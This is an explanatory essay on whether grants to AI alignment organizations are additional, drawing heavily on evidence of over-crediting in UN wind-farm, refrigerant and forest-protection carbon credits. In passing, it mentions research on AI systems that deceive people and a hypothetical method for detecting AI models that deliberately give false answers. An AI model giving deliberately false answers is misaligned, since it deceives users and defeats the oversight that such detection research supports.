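# Estimating whether a grant to an AI alignment organization changes what would have happened anyway

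## What it means for a grant to change an outcome

A payment has additionality if it causes something that would not have happened without it. Buyers of carbon credits and aid agencies have argued about additionality for decades, because both pay for projects that might have gone ahead anyway. Donors to AI alignment, the field of research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have the same problem because several funders often consider the same organization in the same year, and the people it would hire could do similar work elsewhere.

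### One request, three funders

Suppose an alignment organization asks a donor for $1 million to hire four researchers for a year at $250,000 each, including computing and overhead. It has sent the same request to a large foundation and a small fund.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that opened in 2022, is a real organization of this kind. It studies how AI systems fail under deliberate attack and how they deceive people, and it also runs workshops and trains newcomers. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters, including Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of AI safety, and in 2025 it gave almost seven times as much as the next funder listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and its main donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz.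 Applicants in this field commonly ask more than one funder for money. Lightcone Commons, a joint grant round that opened in 2026, imports applications that people first sent to other platforms.

The donor in the example wants to know what the $1 million would change, and that breaks into three questions:

1. Does the organization end up with more money?
2. Do people in the field do more work?
3. Does the outcome differ from what others would have produced?

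Suppose the donor gives the full $1 million. The foundation had planned to give $500,000, but it sees that the request is covered and spends its money elsewhere. The small fund had planned to refuse. The organization therefore has $1 million instead of $500,000 and hires four researchers instead of two. The two extra researchers leave another alignment nonprofit, where they worked on much the same problem, and that nonprofit finds no replacements. At the end of the year, the four publish a method for detecting AI models that deliberately give false answers. A university group had nearly the same method in draft and would have published it four months later.

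The organization ended up with more money, but the field did about as much work on the problem as before and would have had the method anyway. The organization's annual report will still accurately list four hires and a published method.

The three questions follow a distinction that aid evaluators already make. The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) applies the word "additional" to inputs, activities or results. Any of these can be additional because it is larger, better or faster, because it happens in a different place or for different people, or because it happens at all. Many aid institutions also separate financial additionality (money the market would not have supplied) from development additionality (results). The grant in the example has some financial additionality but, so far, no development additionality.

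*Methodology for assessing the quality of carbon credits* (Schneider, Fallasch and colleagues, 2022) counts emission cuts as additional only if the activity behind them would not have happened without the incentive from the credits. This yes-or-no test suits a wind farm, which is either built or not, but it fits badly with an organization that hired four people with a grant and would have hired two without it. For grants, it is more useful to treat additionality as a quantity. A draft government *Policy Evaluation Glossary* does this by defining it as the output with the programme minus the output that would have occurred anyway.

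### The year that did not happen

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the grant. In the example it is the year in which the foundation pays $500,000, the organization hires two people and the university group publishes first. Evaluators write the effect of a grant as a difference,

effect = Y(with the grant) − Y(without the grant),

where Y is whatever the donor cares about. Only one of the two terms ever occurs. If the donor pays, nobody can observe Y without the grant, in that year or any other.

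A donor can estimate the counterfactual, what would have happened without the grant, and use that estimate as a baseline for measuring the grant's effect. Suppose an organization raises $1 million with the grant and would have raised $500,000 without it. A donor who assumes it would have raised nothing will claim $1 million of extra funding, twice the true figure.

People often leave out the baseline without noticing. MATS, which trains people for alignment research, reports that over 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security, and Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) repeats the figure. But it covers only the outcome with the program. MATS admits between 4% and 7% of applicants, and those it admits may well have entered the field anyway. If half of them would have, the program's effect is closer to 40 percentage points than to 80.

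A donor who does not know what the other funders will do can still estimate the chance that a project would go ahead without the donor's grant. Suppose each of the two other funders has a 40% chance of paying the full $1 million, and they decide independently. The chance that both refuse is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so there is a 36% chance that the project depends on the donor's grant. If the two funders always make the same decision, that chance rises to 60%. Donors rarely know how correlated other funders' decisions are, even though the correlation can change the estimate this much.

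The same reasoning applies to people and ideas. Replaceability is the chance that other people would have done the same work or reached the same result soon anyway. In the example it is close to 100%, because the university group had a draft. Staff would also have done something else with their time. *Giving Multipliers* (Flynn-Do, 2022), a study of fundraising charities for the donor organization Founders Pledge, adds a cost of roughly twice their salary, on top of their wages, for staff who have pledged to give to charity, since they could have earned more and given it away. In Flynn-Do's example, seven of ten employees have made the pledge, and this correction alone cuts the charity's estimated return to 42% of its original value. Flynn-Do says the factor of two is a guess, but leaving out the correction would assume that this added cost is zero.

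A grant's effect also depends on what the donor would otherwise have done with the money. *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual* (abrahamrowe, 2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two ways to redirect $1 million. An adviser could move it from work that yields 95 units of good per dollar to work that yields 105, or from work that yields nothing to work that yields 10. Both moves add 10 million units. If a donor would otherwise have funded a similar alignment group, the grant has to do more good than funding that group would have.

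### Money that moves

Half of the donor's $1 million replaced money the organization was already going to receive. This can happen because of fungibility, the ability of a recipient or another funder to move its own money elsewhere once a grant arrives. For instance, if the donor earmarks the $1 million for research, the organization can take $200,000 of savings it had reserved for research and spend it on an office.

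Crowding out happens when a grant causes other funders to give less to the same work, as when the foundation withdraws its $500,000. Crowding in is the reverse. For example, the small fund, which never likes to pay for a project alone, might add $100,000 because the donor went first. Some donors try to cause crowding in by attaching conditions to their grants. According to Manifund, the investor Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons on condition that other funders also put in $10 million.

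The foundation's $500,000 is displaced money, meaning money that another funder would have spent on the work and now spends on something else. Flynn-Do gives an example in which Cheerful Charity can use $100 and Brilliant Benefactor will supply whatever it lacks. When Gracious Giver donates $50, the charity still ends up with $100, and the real effect of the gift is whatever Brilliant Benefactor does with the spare $50. The story of the four researchers left out this effect. If the foundation spends its $500,000 on a good project that nobody else would have funded, the donor has changed an outcome, though at an organization the donor may never have heard of. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, has a formula for estimating the value of this effect in its malaria grants.

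A grant seldom displaces other funding exactly dollar for dollar. Flynn-Do notes that another funder who hasn't noticed the grant may give anyway, which leaves the charity with more than it can use, and that seed money can help a small group grow until it can use more money from every funder.

An organization's room for more funding is the extra money it could use well and would not otherwise receive. In this example, the organization can use $1 million and would get $500,000 from the foundation, so its room for more funding is $500,000. A funding bar is the minimum expected value per dollar at which a funder will make a grant, so a foundation that refuses anything below 10 units of good per dollar has a bar of 10.

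If a request clears the foundation's bar, the foundation would probably have paid, and much of the donor's money will replace the foundation's. If it falls short, the donor's money is far more likely to be additional, but a well-staffed funder has looked at the work and judged it not worth the price, so high additionality is partly a warning sign. Donors can still find good requests to fund because funders disagree, see different applications and run short of staff. Flynn-Do concludes that no common bar really exists, and that an organization only has to appeal to one funder. This also means that any one of several funders may fund a good request before the donor does.

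### The next dollar and the average dollar

A marginal grant is the next grant a funder would make, or the last one it made. The effect of an average grant is the total effect of the funder's grants divided by the number of grants or dollars. GiveWell (2021) illustrates the difference with a hypothetical distribution of malaria nets in Nigeria. The first $1 million goes to the areas with the most malaria and saves 200 lives, at $5,000 each. A further $2 million goes to areas with less malaria and saves 250 lives, at $8,000 each. The average cost is about $6,700 per life, but no donation saves lives at that price. A donor who gives after the first $1 million has been raised pays $8,000 per life.

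The same is true of the alignment organization. With only the foundation's $500,000, it would have hired its two best candidates, so the donor's money determines whether the third and fourth join. A donor who credits each hire with a quarter of the team's output is partly counting the work of the first two, who would have been hired anyway.

An organization's history can mislead in the same way. Coefficient Giving made its first grant to the program that became MATS in 2019, for $250,000, when it was a side project run by some students. The first cohort had five fellows, and cohorts now have around 100. The chief executive's letter describes many of Coefficient Giving's best grants as far above its bar, often because its staff had to find a founder or help build the organization before there was anything to fund. Those early grants raise the average value of past grants, but nobody can make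 them again. A donation to MATS today pays for the next few places in a large program. That may be a good use of money, but the 2019 grant's record is weak evidence for it.

### Sooner, or only because of the grant

In the example, the field got its method four months early. The *Policy Evaluation Glossary* calls this "acceleration". Under its rule, a policy that only brings forward a project that was likely to start in due course is credited with the value of the change in timing, not the total benefits of the project. If the method is worth some amount v for each month that people can use it, the grant is worth 4v, even if people use the method for twenty years.

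Refusing a grant can likewise delay a project or end it. The organization may find the money elsewhere six months later, or its staff may take other jobs and abandon the project.

A few months matter little for most charities, but alignment donors have reason to care more because the work may have a deadline. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) argues for urgency because transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, and because organizations need calendar time to hire and plan, which makes money now worth more than money in two years. A safety method that appears just after developers needed it may have almost no value. Nobody knows when that need will come, so the donor has to work with probabilities. If it has a 2% chance of coming in any given month, a four-month head start has about an 8% chance of making the method arrive in time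 when it would otherwise have been late. Eight percent of the method's value is much less than full credit, but it may be much more than 4v.

### Where an estimate can come from

Since the year without the grant never happens, every estimate of it has to borrow from somewhere else.

Some evaluations estimate what would have happened without a grant by looking at a comparison group of similar places or people that did not get the money. Studies of forest protection credits and of health aid to governments work this way. A near-miss comparison is a stricter version that compares only applicants just above a funding cut-off with those just below it. If a foundation funds the top 30 of 100 requests, for example, a researcher would compare numbers 26 to 30 with numbers 31 to 35. The two groups should be nearly alike except for the money. The method needs many applicants and a ranking, which the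 US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has and a funder with a dozen alignment grants does not.

Any donor can ask for a simpler kind of evidence, which is what the organization did the last time a funder turned it down. Scientists whom the NIH rejected provide this kind of evidence, as do the grantees who lost expected money when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. One refusal that an organization survived is better evidence of what it would do without a grant than its assurances are.

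Forecasts can estimate the effect of a single grant directly. In *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, the forecasting company FutureSearch had an AI forecaster predict the success of eighteen AI safety proposals if the donor gave nothing, part of the request or all of it. The forecast for no donation is the baseline, and it allows for other donors stepping in. Comparing the forecasts also avoids the inflated estimate a donor gets by asking only how likely a project is to succeed "if I fund it". Careful donors pick promising projects, so the donation is itself evidence that a project is promising. Only the difference between the forecasts measures the effect of the money, and its accuracy depends on the forecaster.

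The remaining method is to reason from the circumstances. This is the main method used to judge development banks, Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose donors react to one another. Carbon markets have turned it into a procedure. Schneider and colleagues check whether the law already required the project, whether its owner considered carbon credits before committing money, whether it would have paid for itself without them, and what barriers it faced. A donor could check nearly the same things about an alignment organization, such as whether it had already made the job offers and whether it would have gone ahead on its own savings. But the applicant, who wants the money, usually supplies the answers.

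## Wind farms and refrigerant plants paid through UN carbon credits

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions and created the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) as a cheaper way to meet those limits. A company in a developing country could build something that cut emissions, such as a wind farm, and the UN would issue it one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it avoided. The company sold the credits to firms in industrialised countries, which could then emit one more tonne per credit. Most of the demand came from the European Union's emissions trading system, according to CDC Climat Research's *10 lessons from 10 years of CDM*. Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, expect the programme to have generated 10.65 billion credits by 2030, about half of them from hydropower and wind.

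A European power company with an emissions limit of 100,000 tonnes can emit 110,000 tonnes if it buys 10,000 credits from an Indian wind farm. If the wind farm exists only because of the credit money, it prevents 10,000 tonnes of emissions from Indian coal plants, and the world total stays the same. If its owner would have built it anyway, India's emissions would have fallen by 10,000 tonnes without the credits, so the company's extra 10,000 tonnes raise the world total.

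So mistakes about additionality do more damage with carbon credits than in most grantmaking, because a credit lets its buyer emit more. A donor who pays an alignment organization for work it would have done anyway loses only whatever else the money could have bought.

### The tests a project had to pass

The developer wrote a document that described the project and argued that it was additional. The host country's government reviewed it first, then an accredited private auditor, and finally the CDM's ten-member Executive Board. Cames, Harthan and colleagues (2016) examined each test in *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?*, a review for the European Commission led by the Oeko-Institut, a German environmental research institute.

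Developers had to show that they had considered the credits before they committed to building. In the early years many could not. Cames and colleagues cite an earlier finding that only 36% of the projects seeking retroactive credits gave any evidence of this, and also cite reports that some developers had backdated documents. From August 2008 developers had to notify the authorities within 180 days of starting. This mostly solved the backdating problem, but developers who would have built anyway could also send a notification.

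Over three-quarters of all projects used the main test, investment analysis. Projects with no income except credits, such as burning off methane from a landfill, only had to show that some alternative cost less. Projects with other income usually compared their internal rate of return with a benchmark. The internal rate of return is the yearly return on the money invested, allowing for income that arrives over many years. If the return without credits fell below the benchmark, the developer could argue that no sensible investor would have gone ahead without them.

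Developers could instead use barrier analysis, arguing that something other than profit stood in the project's way, such as a lack of finance or unfamiliar technology. Every investment faces some barrier, so this proved very little, and some people in the market said that a good consultant could get any project registered this way. In late 2009 the Board told developers to include barriers in the investment analysis as costs wherever they could. The share of projects that relied on barriers alone fell from about 24% to 1–2%.

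Large projects also needed a common-practice check. The developer listed existing plants in the area with between half and one and a half times the project's capacity. If more than three of them, and more than 20%, used similar technology, the project was common practice and not additional. But the developer left out every plant that already had credits or had applied for them. In a country where all new wind farms apply for credits, wind could supply half the market and still not be common practice. The developer could also argue for an area smaller than the whole country, as happened in 24 of the 30 projects that Cames and colleagues sampled.

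### A rate of return that can be adjusted

A rate of return looks more objective than a story about barriers. But it depends on estimates, and the developer chooses them. Consider a wind farm that will run for 20 years and produce the same surplus each year. Its rate of return is the value of r that solves

construction cost = surplus/(1+r) + surplus/(1+r)² + … + surplus/(1+r)²⁰.

The benchmark is 8%. The developer privately expects 8.5% and would build without credits. In the application, the developer makes each estimate 5% worse.

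| | Private estimate | Application |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | $100 million | $105 million |
| Electricity sales per year | $13.0 million | $12.35 million |
| Running costs per year | $2.4 million | $2.52 million |
| Surplus per year | $10.6 million | $9.83 million |
| Return without credits | 8.5% | 6.9% |
| Return with $1 million of credits per year | 9.8% | 8.2% |

On paper, the project is now a bad investment that becomes acceptable with credits, so it passes. No single figure looks wrong, since nobody can forecast 20 years of wind to within 5%.

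The rules did require a sensitivity analysis, in which the developer varies the main estimates to see whether the answer changes. In this example, raising the application's sales estimate by 10% lifts the return to 8.5%, which should defeat the case for credits. But nearly all of 30 sampled developers simply argued that such variations were implausible, and none varied two estimates at once.

Cames and colleagues found signs that developers adjusted their numbers. Nearly all Chinese wind projects used a benchmark return of 8%. Most reported a return of 6% to 7% without credits and 8% to 10% with them, and many were barely above 8%. That clustering may be innocent, because a project that misses 8% even with credits might never apply. The assumed credit prices are harder to explain. The median project assumed €10 per credit, but about 70 Chinese wind projects with returns of only 4% to 6% assumed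 prices as high as €17, which raised their returns above the benchmark. More than half of the Vietnamese hydropower projects they analysed would also have missed their benchmarks at €10. Some developers reported using one investment analysis for the CDM and another for their lenders.

The test works worst when the credits add little to a project's return. In the example they add 1.3 percentage points, less than the 1.6 points the developer removed by adjusting the estimates. *Investment Additionality in the CDM* examined 222 registered projects and found that credits added less than two points to the returns of 26% of them.

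The people who checked the applications had little reason or time to object. Developers chose and paid their own auditors. When an independent organization graded the four largest auditors from A to F, one got a D, one got an E and two got an F. The Board approved over 95% of the requests that reached it, and in its busiest year it had to decide nearly 15 each working day. According to leaked cables from the US consulate in Mumbai, a senior Indian official publicly admitted that the national authority took the "project developer at his word". River Resource Hub's *WikiLeaks Cable Highlights High Level CDM Scam in India* quotes a cable in which executives of leading Indian companies conceded that no Indian project could meet the investment test.

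### Indian wind farms that did not need the money

The claims could have been true even though the checks were weak. Calel and colleagues looked for projects that would have gone ahead anyway, and found them without estimating rates of return.

The study compared wind farms that had credits with wind farms from the same state and year that did not, so both faced the same electricity price and tax rules. If a developer built a less profitable farm without credits, then a more profitable farm nearby did not need credits either. A farm with credits counted as more profitable than one without if it was at least as large, at least as windy and at least as close to the electricity grid. Size matters because planning costs are largely fixed, so a larger farm costs less per unit of capacity.

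In 2011, a developer built a 91.8-megawatt wind farm with carbon credits at Jangi, in Gujarat. The same year, another developer built a 7.5-megawatt farm without credits ten miles away at Surajbari, which had poorer wind and was three miles farther from a substation. If Surajbari was worth building without credits, Jangi almost certainly was too.

The data covered 1,346 wind farms, of which 476 had registered for credits. For 257 of the 476, or 54%, the data also included a less profitable unsubsidised farm. Those 257 farms received 52% of the credits, about 27 million tonnes' worth. The method tends to understate the problem because it misses subsidised farms that would have gone ahead anyway but lack a less profitable unsubsidised neighbour in the data.

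The crucial assumption is that farms in the same state and year differ in nothing else that changes which is more profitable. A farm with credits could have had some cost that the data don't show. To allow for this, Calel and colleagues also ran stricter comparisons:

- With an unsubsidised farm at least 20% farther from the grid, and smaller and less windy by a similar margin, the count falls from 27 million credits to 16 million.
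- With two inferior unsubsidised farms instead of one, it falls to 14 million.
- With comparisons only within the same village and year, it falls to about 4 million.

Part of this fall occurs simply because many villages have no unsubsidised farm to compare with. Still, the 52% is a firm minimum only if the assumption about states and years holds.

Another check supports the method. About 200 approved applications had no matching wind farm, perhaps because the projects were unprofitable even with credits and the developers gave up. If the method picks out profitable projects, it should rarely pick these, and only 6.8% of them met the definition. Owners also built 124 wind farms even though their applications had failed.

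The credits might still have done some good indirectly, by helping suppliers and lenders get started in India. For this to cancel out the extra emissions, each credit that went to the remaining subsidised farms would need to have cut 2.12 tonnes instead of one. That would mean those farms had caused half of India's unsubsidised wind capacity to be built, which is a lot to assume.

Calel and colleagues also compared the Board's choices with a simulated lottery among wind farms. In 996 of every 1,000 draws, the lottery gave fewer credits to farms that clearly did not need them. They trace this to the Indian authority, which wanted projects that would contribute most to national development and so favoured large farms in good locations, the ones most likely to make money without credits.

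### How far the problem went beyond wind

Calel and colleagues estimate that the programme would have allowed 6.1 billion tonnes of extra emissions if the Indian rate held throughout. But Indian wind farms do not represent every kind of project.

The Oeko-Institut's review rated project types by how likely their credits were to represent real, additional emission cuts that were not overstated. Of the projects it covered, 85% had a low likelihood and 2% a high one. Of the credits that projects could supply between 2013 and 2020, 73% had a low likelihood and 7% a high one. These percentages come from judgments about whole project types, not from checks of each project.

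Wind, hydropower and energy-saving projects were rated unlikely to be additional because they earn most of their money by selling electricity or cutting fuel bills, and credits add little. Projects that capture methane from landfills were rated likely to be additional because credits greatly increase their income. The further a project would fall short of the money it needs without a payment, the more confident a donor can be that the payment made the difference.

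In a letter to Cames and colleagues, IETA (2017), the emissions-trading trade association, argued that the CDM's benefits had "far outweighed its shortcomings" and that it had steadily improved. Cames and colleagues agree that some things improved. In a 2014 sample, over 80% of developers gave detailed data for their calculations, compared with fewer than half in 2007. But better documentation could not make up for the mix of projects, which got worse over the same period. In 2007, about two-thirds of credits came from projects with no income besides the credits, and they expected less than a quarter to do so for 2013 to 2020.

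### Waste gas made in order to destroy it

Factories that make HCFC-22, a common refrigerant, also produce HFC-23, a waste gas that is a very potent greenhouse gas and cheap to destroy. Under the UN's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a factory could destroy its HFC-23 and earn credits for the warming it prevented.

Factories had little reason to destroy the gas without credits, so Cames and colleagues rate these projects as likely to be additional. The problem was the baseline, which depended on how much gas the factory produced. Suppose a factory normally makes 100 tonnes of HFC-23 a year. The credits are worth so much that it raises production to 150 tonnes and destroys all of it. It collects credits for 150 tonnes, but only 100 tonnes would have been emitted without the credits.

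Calel and colleagues cite studies by Michael Wara, Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss showing that Chinese and Russian refrigerant factories ran overtime to make more of the waste gas, because the credits were worth much more than the refrigerant.

Factories that make nitric acid had a similar opportunity. They give off nitrous oxide, another greenhouse gas, and under one set of rules an operator measured emissions before installing the equipment to remove them. That measurement became the baseline, so an operator could earn more by running the factory badly during the measurement. The highest reported baseline was 37 kilograms of nitrous oxide per tonne of acid, while the highest standard estimate from the UN's climate science panel was 9. Cames and colleagues do not claim to know how many operators raised their baselines on purpose.

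In response, the EU banned the use of HFC-23 credits in its trading system from 2013. The CDM also changed its rules to set the baseline with a fixed, demanding benchmark that doesn't depend on a factory's own emissions, so a factory gains nothing by polluting more. Cames and colleagues consider the bad incentive solved for both HFC-23 and nitric acid. For newer nitric acid factories, the benchmark fell from 3.7 kilograms per tonne in 2013 to 2.5 by 2020. However, the benchmark is wrong for most individual factories, so some get too many credits, and some with high emissions get too few to make it worth taking part.

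### Paying everyone less instead of judging each project

Many reformers want to do the same for additionality, by setting one rule for a whole type of project instead of judging each case. The simplest version is a positive list, which names types of project that qualify automatically. The CDM introduced such lists for small projects and certain technologies. Cames and colleagues found that some of the listed technologies were doubtful, such as efficient light bulbs in countries that were already switching to them. The CDM never created a matching list of types to exclude, so the lists made it easier for good projects to qualify without screening out bad ones.

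Partial crediting is meant to keep regulators from issuing more credits than there are real emissions cuts. Suppose 100 wind farms each claim a cut of 1,000 tonnes, but only half the farms are additional, meaning they would not have been built without the credits. If the regulator gives every farm full credit, it issues 100,000 credits for 50,000 tonnes of real cuts. Giving each farm half credit reduces the total to 50,000, which matches the real cuts even though nobody knows which farms were additional. This only works if the additional farms still go ahead on half the subsidy.

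Ruan, Fankhauser and colleagues (2025), in *An alternative way to mitigate non-additionality risks of carbon offsets*, simulated two ways of awarding carbon credits. They created imaginary projects based on data from 1,614 Chinese wind projects and assumed that half were additional. In the first system, developers could understate their returns to get approval from a lenient regulator. In the second, every project on a positive list received half credit. Half crediting raised real emission cuts by about 10,000 tonnes per project per year and lowered the value of the credits sold by about $486,000. For each million dollars of credits, real cuts rose from about 16,400 tonnes to 53,300.

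Judging each project individually beat partial crediting only when the regulator was accurate and unbiased and the crediting rate was badly wrong, below 20% or above 60%. Partial crediting's advantage also shrank when the projects in a category differed a lot from one another. The result depends heavily on the assumption that half of the projects are additional, which Ruan and colleagues took from the Indian wind research. Partial crediting works best when the rate is close to the true share of additional projects, so a regulator still has to know roughly what that share is for the group, which is much easier than judging each project.

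The Oeko-Institut now rates credits in a similar way. Haase, Lauer and Schneider (2025), in *The Carbon Credit Environmental Integrity (CENVI) Model*, estimate for each category the share of credits that are additional, the share that developers counted correctly, the share that will last and the share issued only once, then multiply the four. If the first two shares were 50% and 80% and the other two were 100%, 40% of the credits would be good.

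### When the applicant writes the counterfactual

An alignment organization applying for a grant is in much the same position as a wind developer. It knows far more than the funder about its savings, its other applications and what its staff would do next, and it benefits if the funder believes the work depends on the grant. It can encourage that belief without lying. In the wind farm example, the developer could qualify for credits just by choosing the more pessimistic end of each honest estimate.

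The funder also has no rate of return to check, since most alignment research sells nothing. The landfill that burns off methane had no source of money for the job except credits, so it had no reason to act without them. A research nonprofit may have no sales either, but it has other donors, and the funder cannot tell from the nonprofit's budget what they would do without the grant.

Cames and colleagues recommend having developers confirm that the analysis they give the CDM matches the one they give to lenders and investors. An alignment funder could run the same check by asking for the plans and budgets the applicant has sent to other funders and to its own board. An organization that tells one funder it will close without the grant, and tells another that it is growing steadily, would need to explain the discrepancy.

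The refrigerant factories show the risk of rewarding need. If funders give more to organizations that are about to run out of money, careful organizations have a reason to stop saving. A funder could avoid this by judging every applicant against the same standard level of reserves, whatever it has in the bank, much as the fixed benchmark stays the same whatever a particular factory emits.

The Indian comparison is harder to copy, because nobody has agreed on which features make one alignment organization easier to fund than another. But a funder could still use the organizations it refuses as a comparison. Suppose it turned down ten similar organizations and six of them did most of the planned work anyway. The funder could then credit its grants with 40% of the work of the organizations it did support, and no applicant could raise that figure by rewriting its proposal. If the ten it refused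 were the weaker applicants, 40% is probably too high, because stronger ones would have found money elsewhere more often.

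## Forest protection credits and the choice of a baseline

Carbon markets also pay people to leave forests standing, through projects known as REDD+ (reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation). The projects pay for things like patrols and farming that needs no newly cleared land. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) reports that buyers traded 227.7 million credits from land projects in 2021, two-thirds of them from REDD+. Most of the buyers are companies that offset their emissions voluntarily, and the main certifier is a nonprofit called Verra.

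For an Indian wind farm, the counterfactual is whether it would have been built without the credits. For a forest, it is the number of hectares that would have been cleared without the project, which a developer can overstate by any amount. This number is also easier to check afterwards, because satellites have photographed tropical forests for decades, both inside and outside the projects.

### Credits that come from the forecast

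A developer forecasts how much forest would disappear without the project. Every one to five years an auditor checks how much did disappear, and the project earns one credit per tonne of carbon dioxide:

credits = (forecast loss − observed loss) × carbon per hectare − leakage.

Leakage is the emissions from clearing that the project pushes onto other land.

Suppose a project covers 100,000 hectares, and clearing a hectare releases 300 tonnes. The developer forecasts a loss of 1,000 hectares a year, and satellite images show a loss of 300. With no leakage, the project earns 700 × 300 = 210,000 credits for that year. But if the forest is so remote that it would have lost only 300 hectares anyway, the project has saved nothing and still earns 210,000 credits.

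Small errors also matter, because the credits depend on the gap between two small numbers. If the forest would have lost 400 hectares without the project, the project saved 100 and should receive 30,000 credits. A forecast of 500 hectares is too high by only 0.1% of the forest's area, but it doubles the credits.

Developers usually made the forecast by choosing a "reference area", measuring how fast it had lost forest in the past, and projecting that rate forward. The forecast typically stood for ten years. West and colleagues list three ways the forecast can be wrong. The developer may honestly misjudge the threat, conditions may change during the ten years, or the developer may inflate the forecast to sell more credits.

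After 2004 the Brazilian government acted against illegal clearing in the Amazon, and forest loss fell sharply until 2012. Projects that based their forecasts on the earlier, worse years could claim credits for a decline that the government had caused.

### Two ways to estimate the loss without a project

Researchers can avoid forecasting altogether by waiting to see what happens to similar forest that nobody enrolled in a project. One method is matching. Guizar-Coutiño, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects*, did it as follows:

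1. They sampled a 30-metre square of forest every 250 metres inside each project.
2. They drew up to seven times as many squares from outside it, in the same country and type of vegetation. They left out a 10-kilometre belt around the project, in case the project had pushed clearing there. Every square, inside or out, had stood undisturbed for at least ten years.
3. They paired each project square with the outside square most like it in elevation, slope, distance to the nearest town and distance to recent clearing.
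4. They checked that the two sets were alike on average, and dropped ten projects that had no good matches.
5. They compared how much forest each set lost during the project's first five years.

The other method, synthetic control, blends a few large areas into an imaginary copy of the project. The researcher looks for a weighted average of unprotected areas that lost forest at the same rate as the project's land before the project began. Here is an example with two areas, each weighted by half, showing hectares lost per year:

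| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 (project running) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area A | 60 | 80 | 100 | 50 |
| Area B | 140 | 160 | 180 | 110 |
| Average of A and B | 100 | 120 | 140 | 80 |
| Project land | 100 | 120 | 140 | 70 |

A forecast that continued the old trend would predict a loss of 160 hectares in year 4, so the developer would claim to have saved 90. But clearing fell everywhere that year, perhaps because beef prices dropped. The blended area lost 80 hectares, so the project saved 10.

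In practice, a computer calculates weights for a large pool of areas and also matches features such as slope and access. Researchers test the blend by leaving out the last few years before the project and checking whether it predicts them. They also run placebo tests, applying the same procedure to land with no project to see how large a gap can arise by chance.

### What the comparisons found

In *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon* (2020), West, Börner and colleagues used synthetic control to compare 12 Brazilian projects with weighted blends of rural properties from the national land registry. The blends matched forest loss before the projects reasonably well for 10 of the 12. Four projects lost consistently less forest than their blends, but only Maísa's difference was larger than chance would explain in the placebo tests. Nearly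 40% of Maísa's 50,000 credits still may not have been additional.

The 2023 study covered 26 project sites in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia and three African countries. Six showed some evidence of saving forest, with the best results in Peru. For the 18 projects with enough data, the developers' forecasts allowed for up to 89 million credits by 2020. West and colleagues estimated that 5.5 million of those (6.2%) would represent real emissions cuts. Buyers had already used 14.6 million credits from these projects to offset emissions.

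Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues found that deforestation across 40 projects in nine countries was 47% lower than in matched forest. But the matched forest was losing only 0.36% of its area a year, so the projects saved 66,754 hectares in five years, about 0.8% of the land they covered. Seven projects in countries with rapid deforestation made up a fifth of that land and accounted for 74% of the forest saved. A project can halve deforestation and still deserve few credits if little of its forest was under threat.

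The two methods disagree about individual projects. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues found a small benefit in 11 of the 12 Brazilian projects, most of which had shown little or no benefit in 2020. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) compared results for 26 projects that both groups had studied. West's group estimated that 10.5% of the credits were backed by real cuts, and Guizar-Coutiño's group estimated 18.5%. The correlation between their estimates for the same project was only 0.4. So the evidence that the projects as a group earned far too many credits is much stronger than the evidence about any one of them.

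### What developers and certifiers objected to

In *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) published a detailed rebuttal of the 2023 study and asked for it to be retracted or heavily revised. Several of them worked for Space Intelligence, a forest-mapping company, and one belonged to a Verra advisory group.

Their first objection was that the satellite map missed too much clearing. Suppose a map detects a share D of real clearing and wrongly marks a share F of standing forest as cleared. If these rates are the same inside and outside the project, the map multiplies the true difference in clearing between the two areas by D − F. In wet tropical forest, the map's makers put D at 0.83 and F at 0.002, so 100 hectares saved would show up as about 83. In drier parts of Africa, another study implied values of 0.19 and 0.08, so the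 same 100 hectares would show up as 11.

They also thought many of the comparison areas were unsuitable. For one rainforest project in the Democratic Republic of Congo, three of the four areas in the blend were savanna. The project was meant to stop a logging concession, but none of its comparison areas contained one. Permian Global, a forest carbon company, found that the most heavily weighted comparison area for a Colombian mountain project was 900 kilometres away in the Amazon.

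Calyx Global's *The REDD controversy*, a commentary from a company that rates carbon credits, argues that an area of a different kind can still serve as a control if its rate and pattern of forest loss match the project's. Mitchard and colleagues reply that the rates and patterns often did not match. Under stricter tests of the hidden years, 24 of 30 project areas failed. Removing one filter from the procedure also reversed the result for seven projects, including one in Colombia that went from 7,000 hectares saved to 2,500 hectares lost. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to judge a single project.

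Their last objection was that the study had compared its results with the credits developers forecast instead of the smaller number they received, and had made a mistake in converting hectares to tonnes. Correcting both raised the share of real credits from 6.1% in the published version to 9.8%. Verra likewise complained that journalists had compared Guizar-Coutiño's results with developers' predictions, although Verra issues credits for measured results. But only the forest loss inside the project is measured, and Verra subtracts it from a forecast of the loss without the project.

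Verra also objected that the study drew conclusions about all REDD+ projects from 24 of the 93 on its register.

### Forty-four projects and six evaluations

A larger study addresses some of these objections. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six evaluations of 44 projects, 45% of those that had produced credits by 2020. It averaged the estimates for each project and compared the average with what the project had officially claimed.

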